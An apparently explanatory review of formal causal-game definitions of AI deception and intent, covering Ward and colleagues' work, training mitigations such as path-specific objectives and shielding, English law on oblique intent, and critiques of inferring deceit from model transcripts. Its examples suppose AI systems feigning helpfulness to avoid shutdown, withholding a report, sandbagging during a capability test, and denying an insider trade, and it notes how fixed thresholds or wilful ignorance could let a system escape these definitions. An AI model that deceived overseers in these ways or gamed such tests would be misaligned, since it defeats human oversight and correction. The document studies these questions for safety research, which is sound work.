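*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) begins with a shutdown game. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help humans. The human sees this choice, then decides whether to shut the system down. The system gains 10 if it keeps running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An aligned system also gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and the reverse holds for an unaligned one. The human gains 1 by keeping an aligned system or shutting down an unaligned one, and loses 1 by doing the opposite.

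In one Nash equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it didn't. This gives an aligned system a payoff of 11 and an unaligned one a payoff of 9, or 10 on average. If the system acted on its real preferences instead, the human would shut it down when it was unaligned, and the average would fall to 1.

The 2022 paper builds up to deception through three definitions, each relative to an equilibrium:

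- An agent has an incentive to *influence* a decision if some worse policy for the agent would have led to a different decision, however the other agents best responded. Here, acting on its preferences would have made the human shut the system down half the time.
- It has an incentive to *signal* a variable to a target if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision but would have none if the target could observe the variable. A human who could see the system's type would shut down every unaligned system whatever it did.
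- It has an incentive to *deceive* the target about the variable if, in addition, the target acts differently from how it would if it observed the variable. The human never shuts the system down, but would do so half the time if it knew the system's type.

The human gets 0 on average in this equilibrium and would get 1 if the system revealed its type. Ward and colleagues prove that a target always does best when the signaller is truthful, provided that the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's own decision.

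"Incentive" is a slightly misleading word here, because the definition doesn't require the agent to gain anything from the target's mistake. In an example adapted from Paul Christiano, an AI system predicts whether a diamond is in a vault. It gets a utility of 1 for a prediction in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, and 0 for a plain answer, so it gives the coordinates and the human has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human, even though its utility is the same whatever the human guesses. Ward and colleagues later proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from that outcome to its utility, so the system doesn't intend the human's guess.

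The definition also covers information that the signaller doesn't have. Suppose an AI system in a nuclear command centre can pass an intelligence report to a human or withhold it, but can't read it. The human wants to launch a strike only if the report predicts an incoming attack. The system gets 1 if there is no launch and −1 if there is. If the chance of an attack is 20%, a human without the report won't launch, so the system gets 1 by withholding it. Passing it on would lead to a launch one time in five, so the system would get only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The system therefore withholds the report, and has an incentive to deceive the human about something the system itself doesn't know. If an attack were more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the system would pass it on.

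Ward and colleagues see this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A guarantee that a system has no incentive to deceive would rule out lies, omissions and misleading side effects, but most philosophers think deception must be intentional. They also distinguish a *truthful* agent, which accurately signals the facts, from an *honest* one, which accurately signals its own beliefs. They expect that a definition based on honesty would exclude the unread report, but warn that a system could satisfy some definitions of honesty and still deceive people by manipulating its own beliefs.

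### Intent in a game

Defining deception requires a definition of an agent's intent that works when other agents respond to its actions. Hammond and colleagues adapted the 2018 definition to structural causal games with few changes, keeping its minimality condition and its requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. Only the agent's own utility counts, and the other agents keep their existing policies, which may include responding to what they see. In their example, one robot moves quickly around a warehouse, which sometimes breaks things. A second robot patrols when it sees the first moving quickly, and its patrolling obstructs the first robot. But the second robot would have no reason to patrol if its own payoff were guaranteed, so it doesn't intend the obstruction.

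The larger change is that a structural causal game represents the situation as it really is, whereas the model in the 2018 definition represents the beliefs of the agent whose intent is in question. Hammond and colleagues also assume that every agent knows how the game works. They suggest that this approach suits an arbiter or a system's designer, but acknowledge the argument that we should judge an agent's intent by its own beliefs. They also propose extending the definition of intent from single decisions to whole policies, which the definition of deception requires.

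### Belief as acceptance

The 2023 definition's main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target, which can't see the signaller's type, observes this choice and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

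In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The target learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it still thinks the signaller is 90% likely to be strong. Not attacking is therefore worth 0.9 to the target, compared with 0.1 for attacking.

Does the target believe that the signaller is strong? Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from *accepting* it, which roughly means acting as though one knew it to be true. Ward and colleagues treat the two as the same, and argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. By their definition, an agent **believes** a proposition φ if:

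1. it acts as though it knows that φ is true; and
2. it would have acted differently if it had known that φ was false.

The test compares the game with a version in which the agent observes whether φ is true. A target that could see the signaller's strength would attack a weak signaller and leave a strong one alone. The actual target leaves both alone, as if it knew the signaller was strong. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the signaller is weak.

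Acceptance doesn't require much confidence. If only 51% of signallers were strong, the target would still do better by not attacking, so it would count as believing that each one was strong. Someone who treats every gun as loaded may be almost certain that a particular gun is empty, but he accepts that it is loaded because he would handle it more casually if he knew it was empty. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might give a more precise measure of deception.

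Under the second part of the test, an agent can believe something only if it makes a difference to what the agent does. If Bob falsely tells Alice that faulty wiring caused the fire, she counts as believing him only if knowing the truth would have changed her behaviour, perhaps by leading her to sue him.

### The three conditions for deception

Ward and colleagues' definition follows Carson's philosophical one. A signaller S **deceives** a target T about φ if:

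1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false; and
3. S does not believe φ.

In the war game, always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to the signaller. The honest policy, defending when strong and retreating when weak, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the target attacks a signaller that retreats. If the target never attacked, the honest policy would be worth 3, and the signaller would no longer have a reason to defend when weak. The signaller therefore intends the target not to attack, which satisfies condition 1.

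When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that it is strong, which satisfies condition 2. Condition 3 holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its action doesn't depend on φ. All three conditions hold, so the weak signaller deceives the target.

The later definition of intent, which considers each setting separately, gives the same result. Guaranteeing that the target won't attack a weak signaller is enough to raise the value of honesty to 3, while the same guarantee for a strong signaller leaves that value at 2.8. The signaller therefore intentionally causes the target not to attack only when the signaller is weak, which is also the only time the target is wrong.

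Two further examples show what conditions 1 and 3 exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise corrupts the message and the receiver forms a false belief about where the mines are. The sender doesn't share this belief, so conditions 2 and 3 hold. Condition 1 fails because the sender intended to influence where the other submarine went, but didn't intend it to take the wrong course. If the wrong course were guaranteed, the sender would have no reason to send a different message.

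In the second example, a tennis umpire sees where the ball lands with 99% accuracy. A ball lands out, but the umpire sees it as in and calls it in, and the player accepts the call. Ward and colleagues say that the umpire intentionally caused the player's false belief. But the umpire would have called the ball out if it had known the ball was out, so it believes its own call. Condition 3 therefore fails, and the umpire did not deceive the player.

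Other researchers have already applied the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive systems, modelled on biosafety levels. Its scheme covers only systems that deceive by Ward and colleagues' definition. It favours this definition partly because a researcher can test for deception by changing a system's inputs and watching its behaviour, and partly because the definition includes misleading people with true statements or omissions.

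### When the signaller doesn't know the truth

By the acceptance test, the weak signaller in the war game doesn't believe it is weak either, even though it has just observed that it is. It would defend in any case, so no proposition about its strength affects its action. Condition 3 therefore can't distinguish a signaller that knows φ is false from one that doesn't know whether φ is true.

The following test of the definition is this report's, not Ward and colleagues'. Suppose the signaller can't see its own type and prefers to retreat whatever its type is. It still gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for retreating, and the target's policy is the same as before. Defending is worth 2 to the signaller, and retreating is worth 1 because the target then attacks. If the target were certain not to attack, retreating would be worth 3, so the signaller intends the target not to attack. The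 target still believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller would defend whether it learned that it was strong or weak, so it doesn't believe that it is strong. All three conditions therefore hold whenever the signaller is weak, although it knows only the odds of being each type.

One of this example's two weaknesses is the target's threat to attack anyone who retreats. If the target knows that the signaller can't see its own type, it learns nothing from a retreat and would do better not to attack. The threat is part of a Nash equilibrium only because the signaller never retreats, so the target never has to carry it out. Stricter versions of equilibrium exclude such threats, and in 2022 Ward and colleagues said they planned to use them.

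The threat would make sense if the target wrongly thought that the signaller knew its type and that only weak signallers retreat. Standard causal games can't represent this mistake because they assume that all agents share correct beliefs about the game. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) removes that assumption by giving each agent its own model of the game and of what the others believe.

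Their example is an AI system that misunderstands why a human is testing it. The human can see how capable the system is and wants to know whether it reports this truthfully. The system thinks that the human can't see its capabilities and that the test is meant to find out whether they are dangerous. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be less capable, and the human refuses to deploy it because it lied. This isn't deception under the three conditions, because the human never believes anything false. The definition covers only successful deception, although a failed attempt like this one would still interest anyone evaluating the system.

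The other weakness appears if we consider the signaller's intent in each setting separately. Guaranteeing that the target won't attack a strong signaller makes retreating worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, which is more than 2. Minimality then excludes the weak setting, so condition 1 fails in the one case where the target is wrong. But if retreating adds only 0.1 to the signaller's utility, the same guarantee makes retreating worth 1.9, which is less than 2. Both settings are then necessary, and all three conditions hold again when the signaller is weak.

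Neither problem arises in the example of the unread intelligence report. Without the report, the human's decision not to launch is reasonable at a 20% risk of attack. If the human were guaranteed not to launch when an attack is coming, passing on the report would be worth 1, the same as withholding it. The same guarantee at other times adds nothing. The system therefore intends the human not to launch only when an attack is coming, which is when the human wrongly accepts that there is none. The system would also withhold the report if it knew about the attack, so it doesn't believe that there is no attack. All three conditions hold, so the 2023 definition still includes the example that Ward and colleagues had expected a definition based on honesty to exclude.

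Carson's definition gives some reason to think that an agent in this position is deceiving someone. By its standard, Michael deceives Gertrude about the bridge even though he has no opinion about whether it is safe. Similarly, a poker player who raises without looking at his cards is bluffing, and he may win because his opponent thinks he has a strong hand.

But the signaller's ignorance isn't quite like Michael's. The signaller knows the odds as well as the target does, so both should be 90% confident that the signaller is strong. The definition implies that the target believes this and the signaller doesn't, only because the target's decision depends on whether the signaller is strong and the signaller's doesn't. If 90% confidence is enough for the target to believe it, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for the signaller. We could equally say that both hold a reasonable belief that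 turns out to be false.

The same problem arises with people who are sincere but unscrupulous. Suppose a salesman is confident that a heater is safe, but would make the same pitch if he knew it was dangerous. If the heater is in fact dangerous, the definition implies that he deceived his customer. It does not imply that the umpire deceived anyone, because the umpire would have made a different call if it had known the truth. Yet both were sincere, and they differ only in how they would have acted in other circumstances. The salesman's willingness to mislead is a good reason not to trust him, but his false statement about this heater was a mistake.

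*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* suggests that such cases don't arise for algorithms. A developer decides what an algorithm operates on, so promoting a proposition without encoding it as true is an explicit design choice. This may be right for hand-written programs. But a system that learns to defend by trial and reward may never represent its own strength, possibly without anyone having chosen this. Ward and colleagues developed their definition partly to cover learning systems.

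One solution, used in the survey *AI Deception* (2025), is to require the target's belief to differ from the signaller's, whether or not the target's is false. The ignorant signaller then doesn't deceive the target, because both are 90% confident that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller in the original game still deceives the target. However, this solution would require a way to find out what the signaller believes when its action doesn't depend on that belief, and acceptance was meant to avoid that requirement.

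Another solution is to add a fourth condition, that the signaller has information about φ that the target lacks. This excludes both the ignorant signaller and the unread report. But as Ward and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a system could then escape the definition by arranging not to know things. Someone who avoids reading a safety report so that he can keep reassuring his customers isn't obviously better than someone who reads it and lies.

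### Path-specific objectives

If deception requires intent, training a system so that it can't intend to influence the target's decision should prevent deception. *Path-specific objectives* do this by giving the system no credit for anything it achieves through that decision.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, devised the method for what they call *delicate* parts of the environment. These are things for which it is hard to specify a good reward and which a system could easily harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs are an example. Instead of trying to reward the right beliefs, they remove the system's incentive to change them. They score each action *a* by the utility

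U(*a*, Z as it would be under *ā*),

where Z is the delicate part of the environment and *ā* is a default action. The action can earn credit through its other effects, but not by changing Z.

In the war game, the delicate variable is the target's decision. Suppose the signaller is weak. If the default action is to defend, the target doesn't attack, and the signaller scores 3 for retreating and 2 for defending. If the default is to retreat, the target attacks, and the signaller scores 1 for retreating and 0 for defending. Retreating scores 1 more either way, and by the same reasoning a strong signaller prefers to defend. The signaller therefore learns the honest policy, which is worth 2.8 in the real game.

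Sahbane and colleagues turn this into a training procedure with three steps:

1. Remove the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision.
2. Fix the other agents' policies, and give any variable that has lost an arrow a "natural" distribution, meaning the values it would take without the signaller's influence.
3. Train the signaller in the altered game.

The method removes a system's intent to influence something, but the system may still influence it. Suppose both types of signaller preferred to defend. A signaller trained this way would always defend, and the target would be wrong about every weak signaller, just as it was before training. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate part of the environment is *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do much harm. They consider it an open problem to prove that anything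 is stable in this sense. They also show that, except for effects within a single time step, experiments can't determine how much of an action's value comes through the permitted paths. Designers therefore need a causal model of the environment.

It can also remove too much, because a system that gains nothing by influencing a person has no reason to teach, persuade or cooperate with them. Sahbane and colleagues demonstrate this with a second game, in which the target bets on a number that only the signaller can see. The number is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the signaller sends a report before the target bets. The signaller normally gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

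Suppose a correct bet always gives the signaller a utility of 1, but one time in ten a wrong bet would give it 2. Always reporting the true number has an expected utility of 1. Reporting the wrong number in those cases raises it to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the target still does best by trusting the report, which is right nine times out of ten. But the signaller can gain utility only through the target's bet, so if we remove that path, every policy is equally good and the signaller learns nothing.

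### Shielding

*Shielding* checks what a system is about to do and blocks it if it breaks a safety rule. Sahbane and colleagues apply the check to whole policies during training, and use the three conditions for deception as the rule. Their procedure starts with a policy known to be safe, which serves as the reference policy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the best policy for the signaller.
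2. In each possible setting, check whether this policy meets all three conditions, using the reference policy as the alternative in the test of intent.
3. If it deceives the target in any setting, reject it. Otherwise, adopt it as the new reference policy.

In the war game, the honest policy is the reference. The procedure rejects the policy of always defending because a weak signaller who follows it deceives the target.

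Sahbane and colleagues report whether each method led to deception and how well the signaller did. The table adds the expected utilities, using the illustrative payoffs above for the betting game.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive, 2.9 | Deceptive, 1.1 |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, 2.8 | Not deceptive, about 0.4 if reports are random |
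| Shielding | Honest, 2.8 | Honest, 1.0 |

Shielding does better in the betting game because it blocks one harmful use of the signaller's influence and allows the others. But Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and the games are simple enough to solve by hand. Each game has a single time step, and the target's policy never changes. The procedure checks every setting, which would probably be impractical in a realistic environment, so they suggest testing a random sample instead. A sample could miss rare settings, and in both games the signaller has a reason to deceive only one time in ten. They also don't know how reliably the procedure would find good policies in larger problems.

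Someone must also provide an initial safe policy and specify the proposition φ. A policy that deceives the target about something other than φ would pass the check. For a language model, which can mislead people about almost anything, listing the propositions may be harder than checking them.

The problem with condition 3 also affects the shield. Suppose we apply the shield to the signaller that can't see its own type, with retreating as the reference policy. It would reject defending as deceptive, so the signaller would always retreat and the target would always attack. The signaller's expected utility would fall from 2 to 1. The target's would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, because nine out of ten of the signallers it attacked would be strong.

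## Foreseen side effects and the legal notion of oblique intent

Under both the 2018 and the 2024 definitions, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, although he was certain that the fire would destroy it. Criminal law in England and Wales can treat such a foreseen side effect as intended, even in a murder case. Lawyers there distinguish *direct intent*, which covers results that a person acts to bring about, from *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the person did not want but foresaw as virtually certain.

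Ashton argues that a definition of intent for algorithms needs to include both direct and oblique intent. If only direct intent counted, anyone accused of a crime could describe the harm as a side effect of something else they wanted. Ashton also expects algorithms to cause harm as a side effect more often than by aiming at it, because a system that pursues one objective without common sense may adopt careless policies that no person would consider.

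The path test makes this worry more pressing. An agent can directly intend an outcome only if the outcome affects its utility. Suppose the designers of a content recommender leave users' distress out of its objective, and distress has no effect on how long people watch. The system then can't directly intend to distress anyone, even if it causes a lot of distress and predicts it accurately. Designers could therefore ensure that a system never directly intends such a harm by leaving the harm out of its objective.

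### Seven requirements

Ashton drew up twelve requirements for a legally useful definition of intent and later reduced them to seven. Ward and colleagues use these seven to assess their own definition. The table compares the 2018 definition of intending to bring about an outcome with the 2024 definition of subjective intention.

| Requirement | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Partly | Yes |
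| The result can be unlikely, as long as it is foreseeable | Yes | Yes |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view of the world | Yes | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes | Partly |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Usually | Usually |
| An agent can obliquely intend a side effect | No | No |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | No | Partly |

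Ward and colleagues claim that their own definition meets every requirement except the sixth, and say that the 2018 definitions fall short. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, since both use the agent's own probabilities and both allow an agent to intend an unlikely outcome. The 2018 definition does fail part of the first requirement, because it implies that the recommender intends a sleeping user's eight hours of viewing, which the recommender can't influence.

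The 2018 definition meets the fourth requirement better than the 2024 definition. Under the 2018 definition, an assassin who shoots from a great distance and misses intended to kill. Under the 2024 definition, he intentionally causes the death only in settings where the bullet hits, so he did not do so in the actual setting. Ward and colleagues reply that their definition depends on the agent's model rather than on reality. That covers an assassin who shoots at a man already dead, but not one who knew he might miss. To convict the second assassin of an attempt, a court would have to consider all the settings in which he meant to kill, not just the actual one.

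Commitment is also a matter of degree. The 2018 definition assesses a single action, while Ward and colleagues assess a whole policy and count this as commitment. This commitment is fairly weak, because their models contain only one decision and a policy lasts only until someone retrains the system.

Neither definition meets the sixth requirement, and neither was meant to.

### The rule in *R v Woollin*

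The main English authority on oblique intent is the House of Lords decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. In English law, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder, so the question was whether he had intended serious injury even though he had not wanted it.

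The trial judge first told the jury to consider whether serious injury was a virtual certainty. The next day, the judge said they could convict if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords held that the second instruction had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

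It approved a direction from an earlier case, *Nedrick*, with a small change of wording. Where a defendant may not have wanted the result, the jury may find the necessary intention only if they are sure of two things:

1. Death or serious injury was a virtual certainty as a result of what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention.
2. The defendant appreciated that this was so.

The American Model Penal Code has a similar category, acting "knowingly", for results that a person is aware are practically certain.

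The courts had tried other standards. In *Smith* (1961), a driver killed a policeman who was clinging to his car, and the House of Lords treated the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and since then courts have had to decide what the defendant actually intended or foresaw. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but the majority disagreed about whether she had to foresee death or serious injury as highly probable, probable or only a serious risk.

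Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment in *Woollin*, accepted that virtual certainty is a narrow test. It may not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, since the terrorist could not be virtually certain of that death. The terrorist could still be convicted of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

Lawyers disagree about whether foresight of this kind is a form of intention or only evidence of it. According to the commentary *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, the earlier case *Moloney* treated foresight merely as evidence, except for results the defendant foresaw as morally certain. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", and Ashton's formal definition follows him.

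### The aircraft bomb

Ashton tests the causal definitions on an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. An aircraft owner puts a bomb on his plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the people on board, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

In Ashton's version, the owner can plant the bomb or go shopping. If he plants the bomb, it is certain that it explodes, everyone on board dies and the insurer pays. The payout is worth 100 to him, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth k, a negative number. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 100 + k, so he has a reason to do it only if k is greater than −99. Suppose k is −20, which makes planting the bomb worth 80.

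The table shows the value of going shopping if some result of the bomb were guaranteed anyway. For example, if the bomb is guaranteed to be on board, it gets there without his help and then explodes as before.

| Guaranteed | Value of going shopping | Enough to match the bomb's 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| Bomb on board | 101 + k = 81 | Yes |
| Explosion | 101 + k = 81 | Yes |
| Payout | 101 | Yes |
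| Deaths | 1 + k = −19 | No |

The bomb's presence, the explosion and the payout each form a minimal set on their own, so the owner intends each of them. The deaths don't form a minimal set on their own, and they can't belong to a larger one, because any set that removes his reason for planting the bomb must include the bomb's presence, the explosion or the payout, each of which is enough by itself. Under the 2018 definition, the owner is therefore right that he did not directly intend to kill anyone.

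Ashton reaches the same verdict, but by treating the bomb, the explosion and the payout as one intended set. Under the original definition, that set isn't minimal. Ashton's restatement also causes the same problem here as it did with Sibella, because it doesn't require testing the payout on its own when we ask about the deaths. Guaranteeing both the deaths and the payout makes shopping worth 81, while guaranteeing the deaths alone leaves it at −19. The pair would then count as minimal and the owner would directly intend the deaths, so Ashton's conclusion depends on the original wording.

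### Two thresholds

Ashton's definition of oblique intent applies once an agent directly intends some outcome, G, by doing a. The agent **obliquely intends** a separate outcome, H, if either of these conditions holds for a threshold C between 0 and 1:

1. Pr(H, if the agent does a) > C.
2. Pr(H, if the agent does a and G occurs) > C.

The probabilities are the agent's own. The first condition resembles the test in *Woollin*. The second comes from a Home Office draft bill, under which a person intends a result when he knows it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if he succeeded in his purpose.

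The two conditions give different results when the plan will probably fail. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The plan is then worth 0.015 × 80 = 1.2 to the owner, still slightly more than shopping. (With k below about −33, he would go shopping.) The probability that the passengers die is 0.015, so the first condition fails at any sensible threshold. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and everyone dies if it does, so the probability of the deaths given a payout is 0.015/0.015 = 1. This meets the second condition at any threshold.

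This seems right, because an assassin who takes a long shot intends to kill, and it would be odd if a bomber could escape a similar finding by buying a less reliable bomb. The definition depends only on the agent's beliefs when it acts, so the finding is the same if the bomb fails to go off. Ashton extends this to a bomb that the police have secretly made harmless but that its owner believes could explode.

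Oblique intent also helps with the closeness problem. Even if a model of the loop track represents the trolley hitting the man and his death as separate events, the death is certain given the hit, so the agent obliquely intends it.

### What the thresholds let in

Under the first condition, the aircraft's owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, because planting the bomb makes that certain. Ashton calls this slightly strange but unimportant in the example. It wouldn't matter in a murder trial, where the jury has to consider only death and serious injury. But a designer who wanted to forbid a system from obliquely intending harm would need a list of harmful effects, including those nobody thought to put in the objective, because the formula doesn't identify which of the system's many predictable effects are harmful.

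A second weakness, which is easier to repair, is that the formula does not require the action to cause the side effect. It only requires the side effect to be probable when the agent acts, whereas Ashton's verbal definition and the direction in *Woollin* both require causation. If the model had a variable for whether another airline's flight lands safely, the owner would obliquely intend the safe landing too. The second condition also omits causation. An insurer that can pay only while solvent is certain to be solvent when it pays, so the owner would obliquely intend its solvency. Requiring the action to be an actual cause of the side effect in the agent's model would exclude both cases, though not the missed shopping trip.

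Even with that repair, the definition is too broad for some offences. Ashton discusses spoofing, which means placing orders on a financial market to mislead other traders, with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. Suppose a legitimate trading system places orders that it would benefit from having accepted, but expects to cancel 99.9% of them as prices move. With a threshold of 0.99, it obliquely intends to cancel each one. If oblique intent were enough for spoofing, this system would be guilty of it. Lord Steyn warned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law, and spoofing is a good example of an offence that requires direct intent.

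Oblique intent does not by itself imply blame. A surgeon who cuts a patient open is certain to wound them, so a system that refused to cause any obliquely intended injury could never operate on anyone. Ashton leaves these cases to other doctrines, such as double effect and necessity, which can excuse intentional harm.

The formula needs a numerical threshold for "virtual certainty", but English courts have never set one, and juries may not need one. Any fixed threshold can also be exploited. If designers set C at 0.99 and train a system to maximise its objective subject to that limit, the system has an incentive to choose plans whose harmful side effects are 98.9% likely, though a jury would probably find against a human defendant who did the same.

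The other problem is that oblique intent depends on scale. Suppose a recommender's policy gives each of 10,000 users an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm. The recommender does not obliquely intend to harm any particular user, but it does obliquely intend to harm someone, because the probability that it harms at least one user is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The result therefore depends on whether the causal model has a variable for each user or one for all of them. Ashton makes the same calculation in discussing recklessness, where it shows that a fixed limit on the risk of each action does little to limit the total risk from an automated system. Any large vaccination programme with rare side effects is also almost certain to harm someone, so the total probability of harm can't settle the question either.

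### Assigning a probability and appreciating a risk

Under the direction in *Woollin*, the jury must decide whether harm was in fact virtually certain and whether the defendant appreciated this. Ashton's formula uses only the probability that the agent's model assigns to the harm. It deliberately omits the first requirement, for the reason illustrated by the harmless police bomb. Replacing the defendant's appreciation of virtual certainty with the model's probability is a larger change to the legal test.

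A person can know something without thinking of it when they act. The father in *Woollin* surely knew, even the day before, that throwing a baby onto a hard surface would seriously injure him. The case would have been easy under a formula based only on that knowledge, but the jury had to decide whether he appreciated this when he lost his temper. The House of Lords did not think the answer obvious, even though the Court of Appeal had concluded that a correct jury direction would have produced the same verdict.

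Calculating expected utility does not close the gap, because whether a risk enters an agent's calculation is a poor test of whether the agent appreciates it. The aircraft's owner would pass this test because he took the deaths into account when he valued the bomb at 80 rather than 100. But an owner who cared nothing about the passengers would have k = 0, and their deaths would not affect his calculation. He would then escape a finding of oblique intent because of his indifference, which should not count in his favour.

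The acceptance test for belief does even worse here, because it requires that the agent would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. If the owner with k = −20 learned that everyone would survive the explosion, the bomb would be worth 100 to him instead of 80. He would still plant it, so by this test he doesn't believe that the passengers will die. The same holds whenever an agent goes ahead despite an unwanted side effect that only its chosen action would have, because learning that the harm won't occur makes that action more attractive. To show that he does believe it, an observer would have to find a different situation in which the deaths would change his decision, such as one where his brother has a ticket for the flight.

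Ashton points out that an investigator can inspect a program and may find its predictions recorded there, whereas jurors, as the trial judge in *Moloney* told them, cannot take the top off a man's head and look inside. But many learning systems make no such predictions. Model-free reinforcement learning, for instance, can teach a system which actions earn reward without teaching it to predict their other effects. The formula then has no probability to use, so the system doesn't obliquely intend anything.

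Ashton also mentions that an algorithm might exploit errors in its own predictions to avoid intending a crime. Courts sometimes treat *wilful blindness*, a deliberate refusal to find out, as equivalent to knowledge. The formula has no such rule, so a system that avoided learning about a harm would be less likely to be found to have intended it than one that learned of it and went ahead. The first of Ashton's original twelve requirements was that an agent can intend only what it is aware of, or potentially aware of. The words "potentially aware" might have covered wilful blindness, but the later list of seven requirements omits this one.

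### Intent without a mind to examine

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and that searching for an inner state is a mistake. A contract can bind someone who privately meant it as a joke, and a company can commit crimes although it has no mind. They would let courts use a list of factors to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. They reject the view of Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions and emphasise holding people to standards of reasonable behaviour.

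On Gervais and Nay's view, whether a system appreciated a risk matters much less than whether the law has a good reason to treat it as having done so. This works well for contracts, where the other party has relied on what someone appeared to mean, but it is less convincing for oblique intent. Courts do infer criminal intent from circumstances, as Gervais and Nay observe, but a jury doing so is still trying to find out what the defendant actually foresaw. *Smith* allowed courts to impute foresight to a killer who may not have had it, and Parliament abolished that rule within seven years.

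The case for imputing foresight is stronger when the defendant is a company rather than the system itself. Suppose a recommender never learned to predict distress in training, but its owner has read a report showing that the videos almost always cause distress. Under Ashton's formula, the recommender has no oblique intent. The owner meets both conditions because it knows about the distress and keeps the system running for the revenue.

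## Whether misleading output shows a deceptive mechanism

A company's emails and reports can show what it knew and wanted, but the evidence about a language model is often only a transcript in which it says something false that serves the goal it was given. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that such a transcript is weak evidence of intent, using the example of a system that flips two coins. The first coin decides whether the system trades on inside information, and the second decides whether it admits to doing so. In a quarter of runs, the system trades and denies having done so. These denials look like lies, but the second flip doesn't depend on the first or on what the user would believe.

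The counterfactual test gives the same result. If the user were guaranteed never to learn about the trade, the coins would land as before, so the system doesn't deny the trade in order to keep the user ignorant. If the coins were biased so that the system almost always traded and then denied it, there would be many more false denials, but the system still wouldn't intend to deceive.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. An observer can wrongly infer deceit, or infer too much from it, by making any of four errors:

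- **Deferred commitment** is treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed.
- **Selection misattribution** is treating a false output as the one the model favoured, when random sampling picked it.
- **Utility misattribution** is treating a preference for a falsehood as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to the preference.
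- **Emergence misattribution** is treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention, when a prompt or training may have supplied it.

Shkolnikov ran experiments on each error with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate rule then selects one, often at random in proportion to the scores. With open weights, a researcher can read the scores before the rule selects a token.

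### Choices nobody had made yet

If you ask a chatbot to choose a number secretly and later ask which number it chose, it will name one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. A model secretly selected one of ten targets and answered yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, which target it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43% of turns in the version with numbers, and nearly every dialogue in the study contained at least one change. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals were drifting.

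Shkolnikov replies that there may have been no hidden goal to drift. In a similar game, the prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point is identical in every run, and a model with fixed weights is always in the same state after processing the same text. The model therefore can't have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. When asked later, the models spread their answers across all ten options, and repeated questions produced much the same drift that Luo and colleagues had found.

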